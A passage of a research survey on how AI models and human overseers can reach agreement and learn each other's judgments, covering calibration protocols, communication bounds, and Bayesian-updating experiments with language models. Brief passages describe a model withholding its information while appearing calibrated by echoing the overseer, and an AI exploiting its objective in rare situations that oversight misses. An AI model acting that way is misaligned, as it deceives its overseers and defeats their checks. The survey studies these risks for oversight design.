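Even perfect Bayesians can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose a draft is suitable exactly when the parcel is late and the customer has a subscription, or when neither is true. The model knows only whether the parcel is late, and the overseer knows only whether the customer has a subscription. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the other. Both give the draft a 1/2 probability of being suitable, so they agree immediately, although together they have enough information to be certain.

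*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by strengthening the calibration condition. The stronger condition, *conversation swap regret*, compares each side's forecasts with a class of rules that use that side's own information. It groups the days by the side's forecast and the other side's previous forecast, and requires that no rule in the class have a lower squared error than the side's forecasts in any group. A model that meets this condition must keep using what it knows about the draft in every round.

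The two sides then reach forecasts at least as accurate as the best rule in a joint class that uses both sides' information, provided that the classes satisfy a *weak learning* condition. This condition requires that whenever some joint rule beats a constant forecast, a rule that uses only one side's information also beats it, if only slightly. Linear rules satisfy the condition because if a weighted sum of both sides' facts is correlated with the outcome, at least one side's part of the sum must be too.

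For Bayesians with a common prior, agreement therefore guarantees predictions at least as accurate as the best linear rule on the combined information, whatever the prior. In the example with the parcel and the subscription, the best linear rule is the constant forecast 1/2, so agreement guarantees only the accuracy of always forecasting 1/2. An overseer whose judgment depends on how the two sides' facts interact would need another way to share those facts, such as telling the model about the subscription.

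These protocols also assume that everyone reports their true beliefs in each round. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) notes that they therefore suit cooperative parties, and it extends the approach to parties with goals of their own. Calibration offers some protection against lying, since the forecasts of a model that keeps exaggerating won't match the outcomes. But it doesn't prevent a model from withholding information. A model that repeats a calibrated overseer's forecast can appear calibrated and end every conversation immediately, without revealing any of its own information.

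### A test with language models

Shi and colleagues tested the exchange of probabilities on pairs of language-model agents. Each agent saw half the cells of a six-by-six maze, and the two took turns for up to four rounds to choose the next move. The models tested were GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano.

Asking the agents to state probabilities, rather than exchange only moves, helped GPT-4.1-mini solve slightly more mazes but didn't help the other three models. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated forecast, given the forecast before it. After four rounds, the corrected forecasts at least doubled every model's average success rate.

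Part of this gain depended little on sharing information. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano, overriding forecasts that favoured up or left worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than this rule after several rounds. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that models can use each other's calibrated uncertainty.

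Sending more information did not solve the problem either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano received their partner's full response instead of a forecast, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% when it saw the whole maze. Both partners in these experiments were AI systems, and each maze had one correct solution. The results therefore do not show how a person would do in such a conversation, or what would happen if the outcome were that person's judgment.

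### Many people and many objectives

A company may need several people to agree with its model on more than one question. In Collina and colleagues' protocol, a single model can converse with all of them. The model has to be calibrated with respect to each person, but each person needs to be calibrated only with respect to the model. The limit on the total number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of participants.

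In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how much N participants, human or AI, must communicate to agree on M objectives, such as honesty, helpfulness and privacy, when they start with different priors. They agree when, for each objective, their expected scores are within ε of each other with high probability. Nayebi assumes that everyone is fully rational and honest, so any difficulty he finds should be at least as great in practice.

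In Nayebi's procedure, the participants first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, then continue as in Aaronson's conversation. For two participants and one objective, this takes on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible situations. The second term is 10,000 when ε and δ are 0.1, but D can be much larger. If 50 yes-or-no features describe a complaint, D is about 10¹⁵.

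Collina and colleagues don't assume a common prior either, but their limit on the number of rounds does not include D. The two results are compatible because Nayebi's participants learn only from each other's messages, whereas the overseer and the model in Collina and colleagues' protocol also learn the outcome every day. Past outcomes take the place of the common prior that Nayebi's procedure constructs, which is why Collina and colleagues' protocol needs so many days.

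The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), proves that for some objectives and priors, any procedure must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives and N the number of participants. Going from 5 objectives to 500 multiplies this minimum by 100, and so does going from 2 participants to 20. For procedures that first construct a common prior and in which no single bit is very informative, the minimum also depends on D and is of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors start.

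Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable. The general bound supports this only if the number of separate values, M, is enormous, for example one for every possible situation, because the communication required grows only in proportion to M. The bound also describes the worst case, and related objectives might take less communication. Nayebi's practical recommendation, in a June 2026 talk of the same title, to choose a small set of objectives to agree on is easier to accept.

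The same work considers participants with limited computing power who learn from samples. When there are many possible situations and limited data, some rare but very harmful situations will go unnoticed, and an AI system may exploit the objective in them. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the cases that matter most for safety instead of spreading it evenly.

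## How well language models learn one person's judgments

The theorems describe ideal learners, and only experiments can show whether language models learn a particular person's judgments in a similar way. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this on flight bookings, first with simulated users and then with real people (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

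### Recommending flights

In each of five rounds, a language model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, who then revealed which one they preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user gave every feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and chose the flight with the highest weighted sum. Four features allow 5⁴ = 625 sets of weights, and excluding the set of all zeros leaves 624 users.

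The researchers compared the models with an exact Bayesian assistant. It starts with all 624 users equally probable and, after each choice, rules out every user who would have chosen differently. Suppose a user has weight −1 for price, −0.5 for duration and 0 for every other feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, one flight has price 0.2 and duration 0.8, another has price 0.6 and duration 0.1, and the third costs more and takes longer than either. The first two have weighted sums of −0.6 and −0.65, so the user picks the first, which is the cheapest. The assistant then rules out a user who cares only about short flights, but not one who cares only about low prices. It bases its next recommendation on the average weights of the remaining users.

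After each round, the researchers tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights without giving feedback. Guessing at random would match the user's choice 33% of the time. The table also includes results from 720 people who played the assistant for some of the simulated users.

| Assistant | Correct after 1 round | Correct after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
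| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Without extra training, most of the models learned little after the first round. More feedback didn't help Gemma, whose accuracy was still 37% after 30 rounds. Part of the problem was that Gemma made poor use of information about the user's preferences when choosing flights. When the researchers asked Gemma what the user preferred and applied the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to its answers, accuracy rose to 48%. But when they gave Gemma the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences and let it choose the flight, accuracy was only 38%.

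Training on 6,240 example conversations made a large difference. The Bayesian assistant often recommends the wrong flight in early rounds, yet its recommendations were better training material than the correct answers. This is probably because its guesses follow from the evidence so far, while the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed. Adding mistakes alone didn't help, as Gemma reached only 45% accuracy after five rounds when the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones.

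The training conversations covered all 624 users, so the tests on new flights did not involve new kinds of people. Tests on other tasks better show whether the models learned a general skill. After training on the Bayesian assistant's flight recommendations, Gemma's score rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products and simulated customers. When the researchers trained it on shopping directly, it scored 84% on that task. Accuracy rose over the five rounds in all these tasks, but five rounds are too few to show where it would level off.

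*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers made the same recommendation as the assistant in 84% of cases, and the version trained on correct answers did so in 69%. The researchers then estimated each version's beliefs about the user from its internal activations and applied the exact decision rule to them. This raised agreement by 2 percentage points for the first version and 9 for the second. The first version therefore makes nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors come from inaccuracies in those beliefs.

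Agreement on the best flight is a weaker standard than the one the merging theorems use, because two forecasters can rank the same flight first but give it very different probabilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the language models gave their top-ranked flight a higher probability than the Bayesian assistant did.

### Whether the models follow Bayes' rule

*In-context learning* is when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) proposed a test of whether this amounts to Bayesian updating. Suppose a model is given 50 verdicts and predicts the next one. It then generates 25 more verdicts by sampling from its own predictions, and predicts the one after those. The generated verdicts contain no new information, so if the model treats the order of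 the verdicts as irrelevant, its later prediction, averaged over many such runs, must equal its first.

With 50 coin flips as data, most of the models passed this test for 25 made-up flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often with 100 made-up flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. As data were added, the uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

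Despite these failures, the merging theorems can still apply to language models, because a model that predicts one token at a time always defines a single distribution M over whole sequences, and its predictions are M's conditional probabilities. The failures show that M depends on the order of the data, which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem allows. They are a bigger problem for Johnston's argument about features, which assumes that order is irrelevant (exchangeability). They also matter if a company lets a model issue verdicts in the overseer's place, since the model's approval rate could drift as it conditions on its own output.

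Gupta, Corona and colleagues reported more favourable results in a later paper, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models broadly follow Bayesian updates on biased coins and deviate mainly because their priors are poorly calibrated. This is a milder problem than faulty updating, because more flips can correct a poor prior.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models that can reason at length before answering. They asked the models to state probabilities in text, and probabilities given this way need not come from a single distribution. A model might give an event probability 0.6 and its opposite 0.5. Someone who bought bets on both at those prices would pay 1.10 for a certain return of 1. When related questions were asked in separate conversations, the researchers found such inconsistencies in more than half of the scenarios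 for almost every model and probability rule they tested. When the questions were asked in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A company that starts a new conversation to get a model's forecast for each draft may therefore get inconsistent forecasts.

Filbry and colleagues also had models identify fictional proteins from up to six measurements. The prompt gave the prior probability of each of eight protein classes and described exactly how the measurements depend on the class. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian calculation. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact calculation. In a game of Twenty Questions, the model's updates stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. On a harder version of the protein task,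 where the posterior has no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

Calculation is therefore no longer the main obstacle for models with reasoning and tools. But in the protein task, the model receives the probability of each result under each hypothesis, and nobody can supply these probabilities for a human overseer. The model has to make its own assumption about how the overseer reaches verdicts, which risks the misspecification described earlier.

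Models may also handle long records poorly. In the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first but did so less well as the interaction went on. A model can err by holding too firmly to its initial belief or by giving the latest data too much weight. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test for the first error, based on the fact that a Bayesian's current belief does not predict the direction of its next change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the second error in every model it tested. A model that overreacts to each verdict would keep moving away from a steady overseer's forecasts, however long the record became.

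### Real people and their stated preferences

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person first rated their preferences for the four flight features, then chose among three flights in each of five rounds. Gemma without extra training matched about 60% of these choices, far more than with simulated users, but it did not improve from round to round. Most participants said they preferred cheap flights, and according to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), models without extra training often assume everyone does. Gemma could therefore predict many choices without learning anything about the individual.

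The trained models improved over the rounds. Those trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers consistently beat those trained on correct answers, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families.

High accuracy is poor evidence that a model has learned one person's judgments. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a more revealing baseline, predicting each person's choices from the preferences learned for someone else. If a model of an overseer predicts 90% of the overseer's verdicts, and a model of a colleague predicts 88% of them, then only 2 percentage points come from learning the overseer's own preferences.

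The preference ratings also allow a rough comparison between what people expect of themselves and what they do. Participants chose the flight their ratings implied in only 60% of cases, although they had been told to choose consistently with their ratings. In the other 40%, a model's prediction can't match both the implied flight and the chosen one, so its error rates on the two add up to at least 40%.

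This is a simple form of the gap between H and T, although rating one's preferences differs from forecasting one's choices. The researchers also scored the models against the stated preferences on 100 new sets of flights. Untrained Gemma did best at the start but got worse as it saw more choices, and Gemma with Bayesian training ended up ahead.

The exact Bayesian assistant handled inconsistent choices especially poorly, and it did worse with real people than the language models trained to imitate it. It assumes that users always follow their preferences, so a single choice that conflicts with a user's preferences makes it permanently rule out the correct weights. About 60% of the participants made at least two such choices in five rounds. The trained models had learned to approximate the assistant's updates without its absolute certainty, so inconsistent choices probably affected them less.

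### How often people repeat their own judgments

How accurately anyone can predict a person's verdicts depends on how consistent the person is. Suppose an overseer judges the same drafts twice, without remembering the first verdicts, and gives the same verdict on 80% of them. The best possible accuracy then depends on how the inconsistency is spread across the drafts.

- If the overseer is certain about 60% of the drafts and judges the other 40% as if by tossing a coin, the best predictor is right on all of the first group and half of the second, or 80% overall.
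- If the overseer is equally unsure about every draft and gives the more probable verdict 89% of the time, the best accuracy is 89%.

If the overseer gives the same approve-or-reject verdict on a share r of cases when judging them again, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting the verdicts is between r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. A model that correctly predicts 85% of this overseer's verdicts might therefore be close to that limit.

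The model's forecasts can agree with the overseer's even when the verdicts cannot be predicted accurately. If both give each of two possible verdicts probability 1/2, their forecasts match, even though the model's best guess is right only half the time.

Qiu and colleagues did not have participants choose twice from the same flights, so their experiment does not give a repeat rate. A model could exceed the 60% match between ratings and choices, because it can learn things from choices that the ratings leave out. For example, someone who likes to leave at about nine in the morning cannot say so on a scale that runs from the earliest departure to the latest. If a company had the overseer reread 200 drafts, as suggested earlier, and the overseer repeated 80% of the verdicts, the standard error of that rate would be about 3 percentage points.

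### What additional judgments add

Several studies suggest that a model gains most from the first few judgments. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicts which of two chatbot answers a particular user of the comparison site Chatbot Arena will prefer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Earlier choices available per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 73% |

Accuracy may have levelled off because the model stopped learning or because it reached the limit of what is predictable. For people who repeat somewhere between 61% and 73% of their choices, the highest achievable accuracy would be 73%. Slow progress would also be undetectable between three examples and four, since each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Drawing on groups of similar users raised accuracy by a further 1.6 points.

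*AltRA-Test* (2026) tested language models as stand-ins for human annotators, giving them from zero to fifteen examples. On most of its five datasets, results changed little beyond three to five examples, but on one dataset two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen. The paper measured how well a model can replace annotators in general, not how well it learns one person's standards.

Few datasets contain thousands of judgments from the same person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses two datasets of real people's preferences. One has 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each. The other has only 40 people, but each compared about 3,750 pairs of summaries. Only this second dataset has enough judgments per person to show whether a model keeps learning after the first hundred. The study splits the people into two halves so that it can test a method on people it wasn't trained on.

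Many other studies simulate their users. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), some users always prefer the more helpful answer, some always prefer the more honest one, and others follow weighted combinations of ten reward models. The model gets four choices per user, and one of the tests includes 20 users absent from training. Simulated users like these never contradict themselves, so a model could in principle predict their choices with 100% accuracy, and success with them may not carry over to an overseer who is sometimes tired or in a hurry. *BayesBench* (2026) had seven open-weight models infer a user's type from film ratings, one turn at a time, and predict how the user would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their estimates still departed from rational updating along the way. A test of the final answer alone can miss such departures.

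All these studies score how well a model predicts people's judgments. The scores don't show how close the model comes to a person's own forecasts of those judgments. Measuring that would require asking people in advance how they expect to judge.

The way a system collects verdicts can also make the measurement less reliable. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a language model predicts a participant's answers to 43 survey questions from their earlier answers. The system fills in each answer that the model gives a probability above 75%, and the participant answers the rest. This saves effort, as does having an imitator ask only when it is unsure. But participants see the filled-in answers, which may sway them as the displayed forecasts swayed the overseer in the earlier example.

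People also change their minds, so a long record can include judgments that no longer apply. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 4,245 multiple-choice questions about users' preferences, some of which had changed over time. Every model did worse on the changed preferences, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked among the four wrong answers at random. Ten of the models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, and accuracy was low even for preferences that had stayed the same. Outdated preferences therefore explain only a small part of the errors, and the models also had trouble finding the relevant preference in a long history.
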